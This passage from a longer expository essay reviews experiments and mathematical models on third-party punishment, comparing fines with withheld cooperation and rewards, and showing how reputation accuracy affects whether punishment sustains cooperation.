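Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that enforcing a norm takes more than one observer, and they expect that real offenders often face several. But this assumes that observers keep paying to punish when they could leave it to each other. Kamei, Sharma and Walker studied groups of observers in the UK and India who, in some versions of the experiment, could also punish one another. When they could, UK observers heavily fined peers who let defectors off or fined cooperators. This led observers to punish defectors enough that a player could no longer gain by defecting on a cooperator. Observers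 in India punished less overall, and letting them punish one another did not have the same effect. Adding observers therefore doesn't remove the second-order free-rider problem, although some groups can manage it by punishing observers who free-ride.

Societies also differ in how willing observers are to punish. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) tested 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents, including foragers, herders and city workers. In one game, a dictator divided a day's wage with another player while an observer held half a day's wage. The observer could pay a fifth of this to take three times that amount from the dictator. Two-thirds of observers did so when the dictator gave nothing. The share ranged from about 28% among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania to over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya.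 Differences in age, sex, education, income and wealth explained little of this variation. In every population, though, observers punished unequal splits more often than equal ones.

The populations that punished more also gave more in a dictator game without punishment. This may be because punishment makes people generous, but it could also be because generous people are more willing to punish.

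### Does the threat make people cooperate?

Fehr and Fischbacher ran no version of their dictator game without an observer, so they could not directly test whether the threat of punishment made dictators give more. With an observer who could punish them, dictators gave an average of 24.5 points out of 100. Dictators typically give around 20% in ordinary games, where nobody can punish. Fehr and Fischbacher call the two levels quite similar.

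*Third party punishment increases cooperation in children* (Lergetporer, Angerer and colleagues, 2014) made that comparison with 1,120 children aged seven to eleven in Meran, Italy. The children played a prisoner's dilemma once, with tokens they could exchange for sweets and small presents. Two cooperators got 4 tokens each, and two defectors got 2 each. If only one child defected, the defector got 6 and the cooperator got nothing. About half the children played without an observer. The others knew that if they defected, another child could spend a token to wipe out their earnings.

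With an observer, 58% of the children cooperated, compared with 25% without one. The children expected 51% of observers to punish, but only about 8% did.

Given how observers and partners actually behaved, a child could expect about 2.3 tokens from cooperating and 4.0 from defecting. Given what the children believed, cooperating was worth about 2.6 tokens and defecting 2.2, so cooperating was a sensible choice based on a mistaken belief. Lergetporer and colleagues also found a second reason why cooperation rose. Many people are *conditional cooperators*, who cooperate if they think their partner will. Of the children with an observer, 64% expected their partner to cooperate, compared with 51% of those without, and they were right that cooperation was more likely with an observer. Expecting a partner to cooperate raised a child's own cooperation about as much as expecting to be punished did.

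Observers rarely acted on the threat, so punishment also cost few tokens. After subtracting the tokens spent on punishing and lost to being punished, children with an observer earned an average of 2.98 tokens, compared with 2.49 for those without one.

The experiment does not show how long such a bluff would last. The children played under threat only once and did not learn the result for three months, so none of them could have discovered that defectors usually went unpunished. When the same children played again without an observer, only 20% cooperated. The experiment also had no observers who could watch but not punish, so some of the increase in cooperation may have come from being watched.

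*The effects of endowment size and strategy method on third party punishment* (Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand, 2015) found that adults overestimate punishment too. In its online dictator game, both dictators and recipients expected observers to punish selfishness more heavily than observers actually did. Dictators who expected more punishment were also more likely to share, but this is again only a correlation.

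Bašić, Bindra and colleagues (2024), in *The roots of cooperation*, compared punishment and reciprocity directly by having 929 children aged three to six play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to the paper's 2021 version, third-party punishment made the children more cooperative even before anyone had punished a defector. Giving them the chance to reciprocate, directly or indirectly, did not raise cooperation overall. The children treated others according to the others' past behavior, but failed to foresee that a good reputation would benefit them. Young children apparently grasp a threat of punishment more easily than a threat of losing help later. This result is weaker evidence about adults, since the students in Engelmann and Fischbacher's helping game helped about twice as often when others could see their record.

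Among adults, *Which is the ideal sanction for cooperation?* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2018) found that third-party sanctions raised cooperation in a public goods game with 280 students. Cooperation was especially high when the third parties could reward as well as punish.

### What happens when punishers are paid

A fine looks less just when the punisher profits from it. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) tested the effect of such profit by paying observers a bonus for punishing. In their first experiment, 950 Americans played a dictator who could keep $20 or split it evenly. Some faced no punisher, and others faced one who could remove either $5 or $10, with or without a bonus for doing so.

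| | Recipient's expected earnings | Dictators who shared |
|---|---|---|
| No punisher | $5.84 | 58% |
| Unpaid punisher | $5.93 | 59% |
| Paid punisher | $4.87 | 49% |

(The percentages follow from the earnings, since a recipient got $10 or nothing.)

Paid punishers lowered sharing, but unpaid punishers, the usual kind in these experiments, made no difference.

The size of the fines probably explains part of the contrast with the children in Meran. A dictator who kept the $20 and paid the largest fine still had $10, the same as one who shared and was not fined. Even a dictator who was certain of being fined for selfishness therefore had no financial reason to share. The children could lose everything. They also knew that observers could punish only defectors, whereas the dictators could share and be fined anyway.

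In a second experiment, 668 people played 12 rounds with changing partners, the first four without punishers. Sharing declined over those four rounds. It then held steady when unpaid punishers joined, but dropped further when the punishers earned a bonus of 5 cents per fine. Paid punishers fined 72% of dictators who kept everything, compared with 51% for unpaid punishers, and 23% of dictators who had shared, compared with 8%.

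At those rates, and with a $10 fine, a dictator would earn $5.70 more by keeping everything than by sharing when the punisher was unpaid, and $5.10 more when the punisher was paid. Paying the punisher thus made selfishness slightly less profitable, yet dictators shared less, even in the first round with a paid punisher, before they could have felt the effect of any fines.

Alam and Rai argue that punishment works mainly by communicating. In their view, a dictator fined by someone who gains nothing from it learns that selfishness is wrong and that sharing will be safe, whereas a dictator fined by someone who profits may conclude only that the punisher wanted the bonus. In support, 72% of people who imagined a game with a paid punisher thought its purpose was to maximise earnings, compared with 53% of those who imagined an unpaid one.

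Two further experiments tested ways to undo the damage. In one, a computer fined every selfish dictator and never fined anyone who shared. Sharing rose over eight rounds, but the gap between dictators with paid and unpaid punishers did not close. In the other, punishers could fine only dictators who kept everything. This raised sharing with both kinds of punisher, and more with paid ones. Alam and Rai say they can't tell how much of the original drop came from fear of unfair fines and how much from a changed sense of what the game was about. Either way, the rule that only defectors could be punished may have contributed a good deal to the large effect in Meran.

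People don't seem to anticipate this, so the popularity of punishment is poor evidence that it works. Alam and Rai let 399 recipients choose which kind of game to play and told them to aim for the highest earnings. 67% chose a game with a punisher, and 42.5% of all recipients chose a paid one. Those who picked a paid punisher with the larger fine could expect to earn $4.73, almost 20% less than with no punisher. When Alam and Rai described the game to other people, 85% thought dictators would be more likely to share if there was a punisher.

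### Do observers punish because they have little else to do?

*Third Party Reward and Punishment* (Almenberg, Dreber and colleagues, 2010) describes the typical design of these games: the observer gets some money, watches a dictator treat a recipient badly and can respond only by punishing. Observers can't comfort the recipient, warn others or refuse to deal with the dictator later. Punishing is therefore the only option for a participant who wants to do something, or who guesses what the experimenter hopes to see.

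Some evidence is against the crudest version of this objection, that observers fined players simply to have something to do. Fehr and Fischbacher never used the word "punish" in their instructions, and their observers hardly ever punished cooperators. In the first prisoner's dilemma, 46% fined a player who defected on a cooperator, but only 4% fined a player when both had cooperated. Observers who just wanted something to do would have been less selective. But this selectivity doesn't show that observers would still pay to fine someone if they could respond in another way.

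In *Costly third-party punishment in young children*, McAuliffe, Jordan and Warneken (2015) found that six-year-olds punished unfair splits between two absent children more than fair ones, but punished less when doing so required a sacrifice. Adults might likewise impose fewer fines if they could show disapproval for free.

Jordan and colleagues tested two more specific doubts about the design. One is that observers punish out of envy, because the standard game gives them half as much as the dictator. The other is that people may misjudge how angry they would be when they answer by the *strategy method*, in which observers state in advance how they would respond to every possible choice by the dictator. Fehr and Fischbacher, Henrich and colleagues, and Lergetporer and colleagues all used this method, which yields more data.

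In the main experiment by Jordan and colleagues, 323 observers saw a dictator with 50 cents who could give half or nothing. Some observers had 25 cents and others had 50. Some decided in advance how they would respond, while others responded to an actual choice. They could all spend up to 10 cents. The table shows how many cents they spent on average to punish a dictator who gave nothing.

| | Observer had 25 cents | Observer had 50 cents |
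|---|---|---|
| Answered in advance | 2.32 | 1.94 |
| Responded to an actual choice | 2.33 | 1.63 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Observers with 25 cents did report more envy, so they had noticed that the dictator was richer, but heavier punishment went with anger, not envy. Poorer observers might have been more envious but also less able to afford a fine, which would hide the effect of envy. Jordan and colleagues therefore varied both players' money in a second experiment with 153 observers. Doubling everyone's money made no difference to punishment, and if anything, observers who were poorer than the dictator spent slightly less on it than the others.

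Fehr and Fischbacher's prisoner's dilemma experiment also provides evidence against envy as the motive for punishing. When both players had defected, about a fifth of observers fined them, although each player had 25 points and the observer had 40.

Envy and the strategy method are therefore unlikely to explain the punishment in these experiments. But the broader objection still applies, because the stakes in the tests by Jordan and colleagues were a few cents and their observers, too, could only punish or do nothing.

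### Punishing to protect oneself

Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, propose that observers punish to deter people from mistreating the observers themselves. If so, even genuine anger at a dictator need not reflect concern for the recipient. In the small groups in which humans evolved, somebody who cheated your neighbour might well cheat you next. On this *deterrence hypothesis*, people still react as if that were so, even in an anonymous game played only once. The rival view is that people punish to uphold the group's rules, whoever the victim is.

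Krasnow and colleagues first tested whether how someone treats one person predicts how they treat another. In a study with 119 people in California, dictators divided $10 with a recipient. They also chose repeatedly between money for themselves and money for either the recipient or an observer, which measured how much they valued each. Dictators who gave the recipient less also valued the observer less (a correlation of 0.43). Observers expected this, and those who thought the dictator cared little about them punished more. However, observers' guesses about how much the dictator valued them and how much the dictator valued the recipient were so similar that the study could not show which guess led them to punish.

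A second study, with about 400 people online, separated them. The dictator split a separate dollar with each of three other players, giving each one either 10 or 50 cents. Some observers knew only what one other person had received. They had 50 cents of their own, and spent about 5 cents more of it on punishment when that person had received 10 cents rather than 50. Other observers knew what both they and another person had received. They punished mainly when they had received only 10 cents themselves. The amount the other person received had about one-seventh as much effect, which was not statistically significant.

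Krasnow and colleagues conclude that observers use how someone treats a stranger as a clue to how that person would treat them, and ignore it once they have better evidence. They doubt that a wish to impress future partners can explain this, since fining a dictator who treated you well but mistreated a stranger would be an excellent way to look fair-minded.

The result fits the deterrence hypothesis, but it is less decisive than they suggest. Telling observers that the dictator gave them only 10 cents turns them into victims, and Fehr and Fischbacher had already found that victims punish much harder than uninvolved observers do. People could care about a group's rules and still be angrier about their own loss. Observers whom the dictator had treated well did little to punish the mistreatment of someone else, which is harder to explain away. A lack of statistical significance doesn't prove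 they were indifferent, but if concern for strangers were the main motive, it should have shown up clearly in this group.

If Krasnow and colleagues are right, the woman at the market is less likely to report the stallholder if he has always given her good value than if she knows nothing about him except the broken watch. He could then cheat passing strangers fairly safely, as long as he was honest with his regular customers.

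## Does punishing defectors leave people better off?

Punishing to protect oneself makes sense only if it prevents a larger loss than it causes. In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues found that a punishment option made people cooperate more but left them no richer on average, and that the people who punished most earned least. In their experiment, two people played each other repeatedly, and only the victim of a defection could punish it (second-party punishment). The results apply to bystanders only by analogy, because a stranger who fines someone and never meets them again does not face retaliation in the same way.

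### Punishing a partner

The 104 participants, from colleges around Boston, played a prisoner's dilemma in anonymous pairs. Each round had a three-in-four chance of being followed by another with the same partner, so a pair could expect to play four rounds. Participants then moved on to a new partner, and each played with about 24 partners in all.

Cooperating cost a player 1 unit (10 cents) and gave the partner 2 units in one version of the game and 3 in another. Defecting gave the player 1 unit and took 1 from the partner. In half the sessions, players had a third option, paying 1 unit to take 4 from the partner. The table shows what a player earned in a round when cooperating gave the partner 2.

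| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Punish | 1 | −2 | −5 |

When cooperating gave the partner 3, the first column became 2, 4 and 2, and the rest stayed the same.

Players could come closest to withholding cooperation by answering a defection with a defection. This is a little harsher than refusing help, because it also takes a unit from the partner, but it always pays the player 2 units more than punishing does. In theory, the threat of this response was enough to sustain cooperation. Two players who always cooperate can each expect 1 unit in each of four rounds, or 4 in all, while a player who defects at the start gets 3 and then nothing more if the partner defects from then on. Even so, people without the punishment option rarely cooperated in this version.

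| Version | Decisions to cooperate | Decisions to punish | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner gets 2, no punishment | 21.2% | – | 0.21 |
| Partner gets 2, punishment | 52.4% | 7.6% | 0.14 |
| Partner gets 3, no punishment | 43.0% | – | 0.86 |
| Partner gets 3, punishment | 59.7% | 5.8% | 0.90 |

(The payoffs follow from the other two columns. Cooperating adds 1 or 2 units to the pair's total, defecting adds nothing, and punishing removes 5.)

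Neither difference in payoffs was statistically significant. In the first version, one punishment destroyed as much as five acts of cooperation created, so a little punishment cancelled out the gains from a large rise in cooperation.

### Did punishing cause the low earnings?

For each additional time a player punished during the session, their average payoff was lower by 0.042 units a round in the first version and 0.029 in the second. Someone who punished ten times in the first version therefore earned about 0.4 units a round less than someone who never did, in a game where full cooperation was worth 1. The five highest earners in that version never punished. Low earners were more likely to punish, while high earners tended to answer a defection with a defection, much like *tit for tat*, a strategy that copies the partner's last move.

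One game printed by Dreber and colleagues shows how punishment could leave both players much worse off. The first player cooperated but the second defected, so the first punished in the next round. The second defected once more and then punished four times in a row, while the first punished twice more and then defected. After six rounds, the first player had −20 units and the second had −14. If both had defected in every round, each would have finished with 0.

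People who punish more earn less partly because each punishment pays them 2 units less than defecting would. Spread over the 79 rounds that people played on average, that lowers a player's payoff by about 0.025 units a round, which is most of the gap in the second version and more than half of it in the first. But a punisher could win the money back if the partner then cooperated more, and we can't tell from the correlation what the partner would have done without the punishment.

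Punishers may also have earned less because they happened to have worse partners. To check this, Dreber and colleagues looked only at what players did after a defection, and found that those more likely to punish still earned less. Punishers also cooperated as often as everyone else. This check rules out the possibility that punishers earned less simply because they met more defections, but it treats all defections alike. If people forgive a single defection and punish only partners who defect repeatedly, punishers will earn less even if punishing does them no harm. Losses can also lead to punishing, since a player who has just lost 4 units to a punishment may punish back.

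The correlation also doesn't measure how much punishers helped other people. In the first version, unprovoked defections became more common over the session when players couldn't punish, but not when they could. The highest earners may have earned more because lower earners had already punished their partners for defecting. Comparing whole sessions would capture this benefit, but Dreber and colleagues ran only one session of each kind.

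### What defectors do after a punishment

A more direct test is to observe how a defector behaves in the next round. Bone, Wallace and colleagues did this with 120 people in London in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (2015). They suspected that retaliation had done so much damage in the earlier experiment because both players could punish each other equally severely. In ordinary life, they reasoned, the strong usually punish the weak, who are afraid to retaliate.

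Each participant played 50 rounds with one partner and 50 with another. The payoffs for cooperating and defecting were the same as in the first table above. Punishers paid 1 unit to take 4 units from their partner if they were "strong", or 1 unit if they were "weak". Players decided whether to punish in a separate step at the end of each round, so they could cooperate and still punish a partner who had defected. The table shows how often players who defected against a cooperating partner switched to cooperating in the next round.

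| Defector | Partner | If not punished | If punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak or strong | 43% | 35% |
| Strong | Weak | 59% | 61% |
| Strong | Strong | 71% | 22% |

Punishment never made defectors more likely to cooperate, and between two strong players it was followed by much less cooperation. Bone and colleagues counted it as retaliation when a player who had been fined for defecting fined their partner in the next round, even though the partner was now cooperating. Weak players retaliated against strong partners 21% of the time, strong players retaliated against each other 24% of the time, and nobody retaliated against a weak partner. This pattern was also unexpected. Bone and colleagues suggest that a fine that hurts the target much more than the punisher may look like an attempt to get ahead. However, they had only 107 chances to observe retaliation.

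As in the Boston experiment, players chose whom to punish, and they may have picked the partners least likely to change. Comparing strong partners with weak ones avoids this problem, because the experimenters decided at random who was strong, and the result is more favourable to punishment. Both weak and strong players cooperated more with strong partners (77% against 70% for weak players, and 84% against 78% for strong ones). The threat of a heavy fine may therefore have worked, as it did with the children in Meran, even though the fines themselves did not. Some of the increase could instead reflect who chose to play, since players could sit out any round and the percentages exclude those rounds. Weak players sat out 19% of rounds with strong partners and 12% with weak ones, so the figures for strong partners may leave out more of the least cooperative players.

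Withholding cooperation was no better than punishment at getting defectors to cooperate. Defectors switched to cooperating only 10% of the time when their partner had also defected, compared with 48% when their partner had cooperated. Sitting out a round also seemed to make a defecting partner less likely to cooperate afterwards. Answering defection with defection costs less than imposing a fine, but it can keep both players defecting.

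### Refusing a reward instead of imposing a fine

In *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) added a second stage to each round of a public goods game so that players could respond to a single group member. The 192 participants played in fixed groups of four for 50 rounds, without knowing how many rounds there would be. In each round, players received 20 units and decided how many to contribute. The computer multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among the group.

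Sixteen control groups did nothing else. In the other groups, players then chose how to act towards each of the other three members. In 10 groups they could pay 4 units to take 12 away from someone, in 11 groups they could pay 4 to give someone 12, and in another 11 they could do either.

Someone who keeps 20 units instead of contributing them gains 12, because a contribution of 20 returns only 8 to the contributor. A single fine or a single refused reward costs the free rider those 12 units. Imposing the fine costs the punisher 4 units, whereas refusing the reward saves 4. The fine therefore destroys 16 units in total, while the refusal only forgoes the 8 that a reward would have created.

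In the reward-only groups, players who contributed less than their group's average were less likely to get rewards, and only those who contributed 16 units or more were more likely than not to get one from a given member. Contributions declined in the control groups but stayed high in the other three kinds of group, with no sign that fines worked better than rewards.

The groups with rewards ended up much richer, and even the poorest reward-only group earned more than the richest punishment-only group. This gap in earnings overstates the difference in how well people behaved, because rewards created money that the other groups couldn't earn. A player whose group contributed everything got 32 units a round, and mutual rewards among all four members added another 24. The groups with punishment and the groups with rewards earned about the same share of their possible maximum.

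When players could choose either action, they increasingly chose rewards, and eight of the 11 groups reached full contributions and full mutual rewarding with few or no fines. Groups more willing to reward good contributors also contributed more, while willingness to fine low contributors made no difference. This is a correlation among about ten groups, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the Boston one, but Rand and colleagues found that it remained after they allowed for each group's first-round contributions.

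They argue that what matters is being able to respond to one person at a time, and that refusing a reward is "effectively a form of punishment". That seems right, but the experiment can't show whether people contributed because they feared losing rewards or because they wanted to repay them. The refusals, like the fines, were also direct reciprocity, because they came from members whom the free rider had harmed.

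### Longer games

The punishment-only groups in this experiment earned more than the control groups in the second half of the game, which doesn't fit the title *Winners Don't Punish*. The length of the game probably explains much of the difference. Dreber and colleagues had conceded that punishment might raise earnings in longer experiments, and later in 2008 the economists Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton showed that it could (reported in Yong 2008, *Why punishment is worth it in the end*).

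Gächter and colleagues put 207 people into fixed groups of three and told them they would play either 10 or 50 rounds. Players got 20 tokens a round, and each token contributed returned half a token to every member. In some groups, players could also spend a token to take three from another member. The table compares those groups with groups without fines, in tokens per player per round.

| Effect of allowing fines | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
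|---|---|---|
| Extra contributions | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| What those contributions added to earnings | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Change in earnings after fines | −4.7 | about +3 |
| Implied cost of fines | 6.5 | about 1.8 |

(The second and fourth rows follow from the others, since each extra token contributed raises a group's average earnings by half a token.)

Players in longer games cooperated more and imposed far fewer fines. In Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Gächter attributes this to free riders knowing that punishers are present, so "punishment just works as a threat". Players who expected 50 rounds contributed more and fined less from the beginning, so having more time to recover the early costs was not the only advantage of a longer game. Earnings fell sharply in the final round, when no future rounds remained for the threat to affect.

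Gächter and colleagues' result is about groups, so it doesn't show whether members who punished gained as much as those who left it to others. Roberts (2013) argues in *When Punishment Pays* that punishers in repeated group games can profit. In Gächter's game, spending 4 tokens takes 12 from a free rider, which is more than the 10 he gained by keeping his tokens. If he contributes all 20 in the next round, the punisher gets 10 tokens back, and so does the third member, who spent nothing on punishment. Bystanders outside the group would get nothing back whether or not they punished, so these gains offer little support for third-party punishment.

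Retaliation can also cancel the gains. Bone and colleagues cite evidence that punishment lowers earnings even in long games when players can retaliate. But in the 50-round games of Rand and colleagues, players could see who had fined them, and the groups with fines still earned more than the control groups. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* notes that punishers outside the laboratory also risk injury and may lose their relationship with the person they punish.

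### Cheap fines and accurate information

Whether punishment works depends partly on how much a fine costs the punisher and how much it takes from the person punished. At Gächter's rate, where each token spent takes away three, cancelling a free rider's gain of 10 tokens costs the punisher 3.3, and the two of them lose 13.3 altogether. If each token spent took away only one, the punisher would have to spend 10 and the total loss would be 20. Egas and Riedl varied both the cost and the impact of fines in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation* (2008). Cooperation lasted only when fines cost the punisher little and took a lot from the person punished. But people also earned least under those conditions, because the fines destroyed more than the extra cooperation created. Punishment strong enough to sustain cooperation therefore doesn't leave people better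 off unless the threat alone soon becomes enough.

Whether punishment leaves people better off also depends on how accurately punishers know who defected. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) ran long public goods games in which players had either accurate or imperfect information about one another's contributions. With accurate information, harsher fines led to higher earnings. With imperfect information, ordinary fines lowered earnings even in the long run, and very severe fines only brought earnings back to about the level without punishment. This is a particular concern when bystanders punish, because they often know of an offence only by hearsay.

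No single figure for the effect of punishment on earnings is likely to hold everywhere. Alsobay and colleagues found that punishment reduced efficiency on average across their first 320 conditions. They then tested 20 new settings with and without punishment, running each game 8 to 12 times. Punishment cut efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. The best predictor of its effect was whether players could talk to each other in a chat window. Longer games made punishment more worthwhile, but by how much also depended on whether players could chat.

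## When does theory favour punishing over withholding?

With a mathematical model, researchers can vary how much a punisher loses, how much the punished person loses and how accurate people's information is, one at a time. Ohtsuki and colleagues built a model in which people can help, refuse or punish, and found that a population nearly always does best by refusing to help defectors. Later models keep most of this set-up but change the mistakes people make, and some of these changes favour punishment.

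### Two rules that can sustain cooperation

The model is a helping game in which a donor can help a recipient, refuse, or punish them. Each player has a good or bad reputation that everyone knows. Helping costs the donor *c* and gives the recipient a larger amount, *b*. Punishing costs the donor *α* and takes *β* from the recipient. Refusing changes neither payoff. Observers then give the donor a new reputation based on what the donor did and whether the recipient's reputation was good or bad.

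With probability *μ*, observers assign the wrong reputation and everybody believes it. Ohtsuki and colleagues measure accuracy by *q* = 1 − 2*μ*, which is 1 if reputations are always right and 0 if they are no better than a coin toss.

A donor can help, refuse or punish a recipient, and can treat good and bad recipients differently, which makes nine rules of behaviour. Observers can approve or disapprove in each of six situations, which makes 64 norms. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked all 576 combinations for evolutionary stability and for full cooperation when nobody makes mistakes. The combinations that passed used only two rules of behaviour, and donors help good recipients under both. Donors refuse to help bad recipients under the *withholding rule* (CD, for "cooperate" and "defect") and punish them under the *punishing rule* (CP).

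The withholding rule works only if observers approve of donors who refuse to help a bad recipient, as people who judge by standing do. The punishing rule works only if observers approve of donors who punish a bad recipient and disapprove of every refusal to help, even when the recipient is bad. A donor who leaves the punishing to others then gets a bad reputation, which removes the second-order free-rider problem. Under either rule, if donors give up less by punishing than by helping, observers must also disapprove of donors who punish good recipients. Otherwise selfish donors could punish good recipients instead of helping them and still get a good reputation.

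Real observers fit neither pattern exactly, because they often give little credit for a justified refusal and don't reliably think well of punishers either.

### How accurate reputations have to be

Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, derives the conditions for stability from one donor's gains and losses. Suppose everyone else follows the withholding rule and Anna meets a good recipient. Observers make a mistake with probability *μ*, so she gets a good reputation with probability 1 − *μ* if she helps and *μ* if she refuses. Helping therefore raises her chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2*μ*, or *q*.

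Anna keeps her new reputation until she is next a donor, and she can expect to be a recipient once before then. As a recipient, she gets *b* if her reputation is good and nothing if it is bad. Helping therefore earns her *qb* on average and costs her *c*, so she gains by helping if *q* is above *c*/*b*. When she meets a bad recipient, refusing saves her *c* and doesn't harm her reputation, so she refuses.

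If everyone else follows the punishing rule, a bad reputation also exposes Anna to a loss of *β*, so a good one is worth *b* + *β*. She gains by helping a good recipient if *q*(*b* + *β*) is above *c*, and by punishing a bad recipient if it is above *α*, because refusing would give her a bad reputation. Both conditions hold if *q* is above max(*c*, *α*)/(*b* + *β*), where max(*c*, *α*) is the larger of *c* and *α*. So unless *α* is very large, the punishing rule can survive with less accurate reputations than the withholding rule.

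But a stable rule may still give people low payoffs. At any time, a share *μ* of people have a bad reputation because of observers' mistakes, however well they behave. Under the withholding rule, these people receive no help, and the average payoff from one turn as donor and one as recipient is (1 − *μ*)(*b* − *c*). Under the punishing rule, donors also punish them, and each punishment lowers the total payoff by *α* + *β*, so the average is (1 − *μ*)(*b* − *c*) − *μ*(*α* + *β*). Whenever both rules are stable, the withholding rule therefore gives the higher average payoff. The punishing rule can be the best choice only when reputations are too inaccurate for withholding to be stable, and only if its average payoff is above zero, which is what people get when everybody defects.

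### The narrow window

In Ohtsuki and colleagues' example, a helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 2, while a punisher loses 0.5 and the punished player loses 2. The withholding rule is stable if *q* is above 1/2, and the punishing rule if *q* is above 1/4. But each punishment lowers the two players' combined payoff by 2.5, so the punishing rule gives a higher average payoff than universal defection only if 1 − *μ* is greater than 2.5*μ*. This means *μ* must be below 2/7, and so *q* must be above 3/7. The table shows average payoffs at five levels of accuracy.

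| Accuracy *q* | Wrong reputations | Withholding rule | Punishing rule | Best stable option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.83 | Withholding |
| 0.60 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.30 | Withholding |
| 0.45 | 27.5% | Unstable | 0.04 | Punishing |
| 0.35 | 32.5% | Unstable | −0.14 | Universal defection |
| 0.20 | 40% | Unstable | Unstable | Universal defection |

Punishing is best only between *q* = 3/7 and *q* = 1/2, where observers get between 25% and about 29% of reputations wrong. Even there the punishing rule achieves little, yielding 0.125 just below *q* = 1/2, compared with 0.75 for the withholding rule just above it.

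Harsher punishment eliminates the range of accuracy in which theory favours punishing. If punishing takes 2.5 from its target instead of 2, the rule becomes stable at a lower accuracy, 2/9 instead of 1/4. But each punishment then destroys 3 in total, so the rule does better than universal defection only if *μ* is below 1/4, or equivalently *q* is above 1/2. At those accuracies, the withholding rule is also stable and yields a higher payoff.

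Milder punishment widens the range of *q* in which the punishing rule is best. If punishing takes only 1 from the target and still takes 0.5 from the punisher, the same formulas give a range from *q* = 1/3 to *q* = 1/2, with a payoff of up to 0.375. The published example is therefore not the one most favourable to punishment. Even in this wider range, though, observers are wrong at least a quarter of the time.

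A population won't necessarily settle on the rule with the highest payoff, and Ohtsuki and colleagues accept that it could be stuck with costly punishment for a long time. They also simulated two groups, one with a norm that supports withholding and the other with one that supports punishing. When people could compare payoffs and move to the richer group, the more efficient rule quickly took over. Ohtsuki and colleagues predicted that punishment would prove inefficient in most experiments that let people build a reputation and choose between helping, refusing and punishing in every round. Ule and colleagues published an experiment with those three choices later the same year.

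### When defectors can hide

Ohtsuki and colleagues assume in their main model that observers always see correctly what the donor did, even if they sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from it. Murase drops this assumption because defectors have good reason to disguise what they did. For example, a stallholder who sells a broken watch will say that it worked when they sold it.

In Murase's version, observers recognise a refusal with probability *ξ* and otherwise take it for help. They always recognise help and punishment. Refusing a good recipient harms Anna's reputation only if observers notice, so helping instead raises her chance of a good reputation by *qξ* rather than *q*. The withholding rule is stable if *qξb* is above *c*. The punishing rule is stable if *qξ*(*b* + *β*) is above *c* and *q*(*b* + *β*) is above *α*.

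The second condition doesn't contain *ξ*, because under the most robust norm observers disapprove of helping a bad recipient as much as they disapprove of refusing to help one. A donor who refuses help instead of punishing therefore gains nothing by making the refusal look like help.

Suppose that *q* is 0.9 and observers recognise half of all refusals, with the same payoffs as before.

- Under the withholding rule, helping a good recipient earns a donor 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9 in future help. This is less than the cost of 1, so the rule fails.
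- Under the punishing rule, helping earns 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.8, which is more than 1. Punishing a bad recipient earns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which is more than 0.5. The rule is stable, and the average payoff is 0.83.

Donors have the same incentive to help in the earlier model when *q* is 0.45, since 0.9 × 0.5 is also 0.45. Yet the payoff under the punishing rule was only 0.04 there, because the mistakes benefit different people. With *q* at 0.45, more than a quarter of the population has a bad reputation at any time, and donors keep losing payoff by punishing them. When defection is hard to spot, only 5% have a bad reputation, so donors seldom have to carry out the threat of punishment, though it still deters people.

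In this example, a mild punishment is enough. Taking 0.25 from bad recipients would just make the rule stable, and the average payoff would rise to 0.91. Punishment must be heavier when refusals are noticed less often. If observers noticed only one refusal in ten, taking 2 would no longer deter anybody, but taking 10 would. Even if the punisher lost 2.5 by doing so, people would earn 0.33 on average, compared with nothing if everyone defected. However, one person in twenty would still have a bad reputation by mistake and could lose 10 for it.

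Murase's result depends on observers erring mainly in the defector's favour. If they also often mistook help for refusal, more cooperators would have bad reputations, and the losses from punishing them would return. Murase suggests a society might create this imbalance deliberately by giving people the benefit of the doubt and punishing heavily when the evidence is clear.

### Which mistakes make punishment worthwhile

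*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) examines two kinds of ignorance that have different effects.

In one version, observers see only some of the donors' choices. When they miss one, the donor keeps the old reputation. This doesn't change the conditions for cooperation, provided that people stay in the population long enough for their reputations to change. If observers see one choice in four, each choice is only a quarter as likely to affect Anna's reputation, but the reputation she gets lasts four times as long, so the two effects cancel out.

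In the other version, information about reputations fades. A recipient's reputation is known with probability *q*<sub>f</sub>, and otherwise neither the donor nor the observers know it. Full cooperation is stable only if donors help recipients whose reputations are unknown. Anna then gets help whenever her reputation is unknown, whatever she has done, so under the withholding rule a good reputation is worth only *q*<sub>f</sub>*b*, which has to be more than *c*. With punishment, *q*<sub>f</sub>(*b* + *β*) has to be more than both *c* and *α*.

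Kim and Murase compare these two kinds of ignorance with three kinds of error. The table applies their formulas to the earlier example, where helping costs 1 and gives 2, and punishing costs 0.5 and takes 2. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the problem doesn't arise, and each row assumes other mistakes are very rare.

| What goes wrong | Accuracy needed for withholding | Accuracy needed for punishing | Where punishing is best | Average payoff there |
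|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the donor's choice, so the old reputation stands | Any above 0 | Any above 0 | Nowhere | – |
| Nobody knows the recipient's reputation | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 1 |
| Observers give the donor a reputation at random | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/7 to 1/2 | At most 0.125 |
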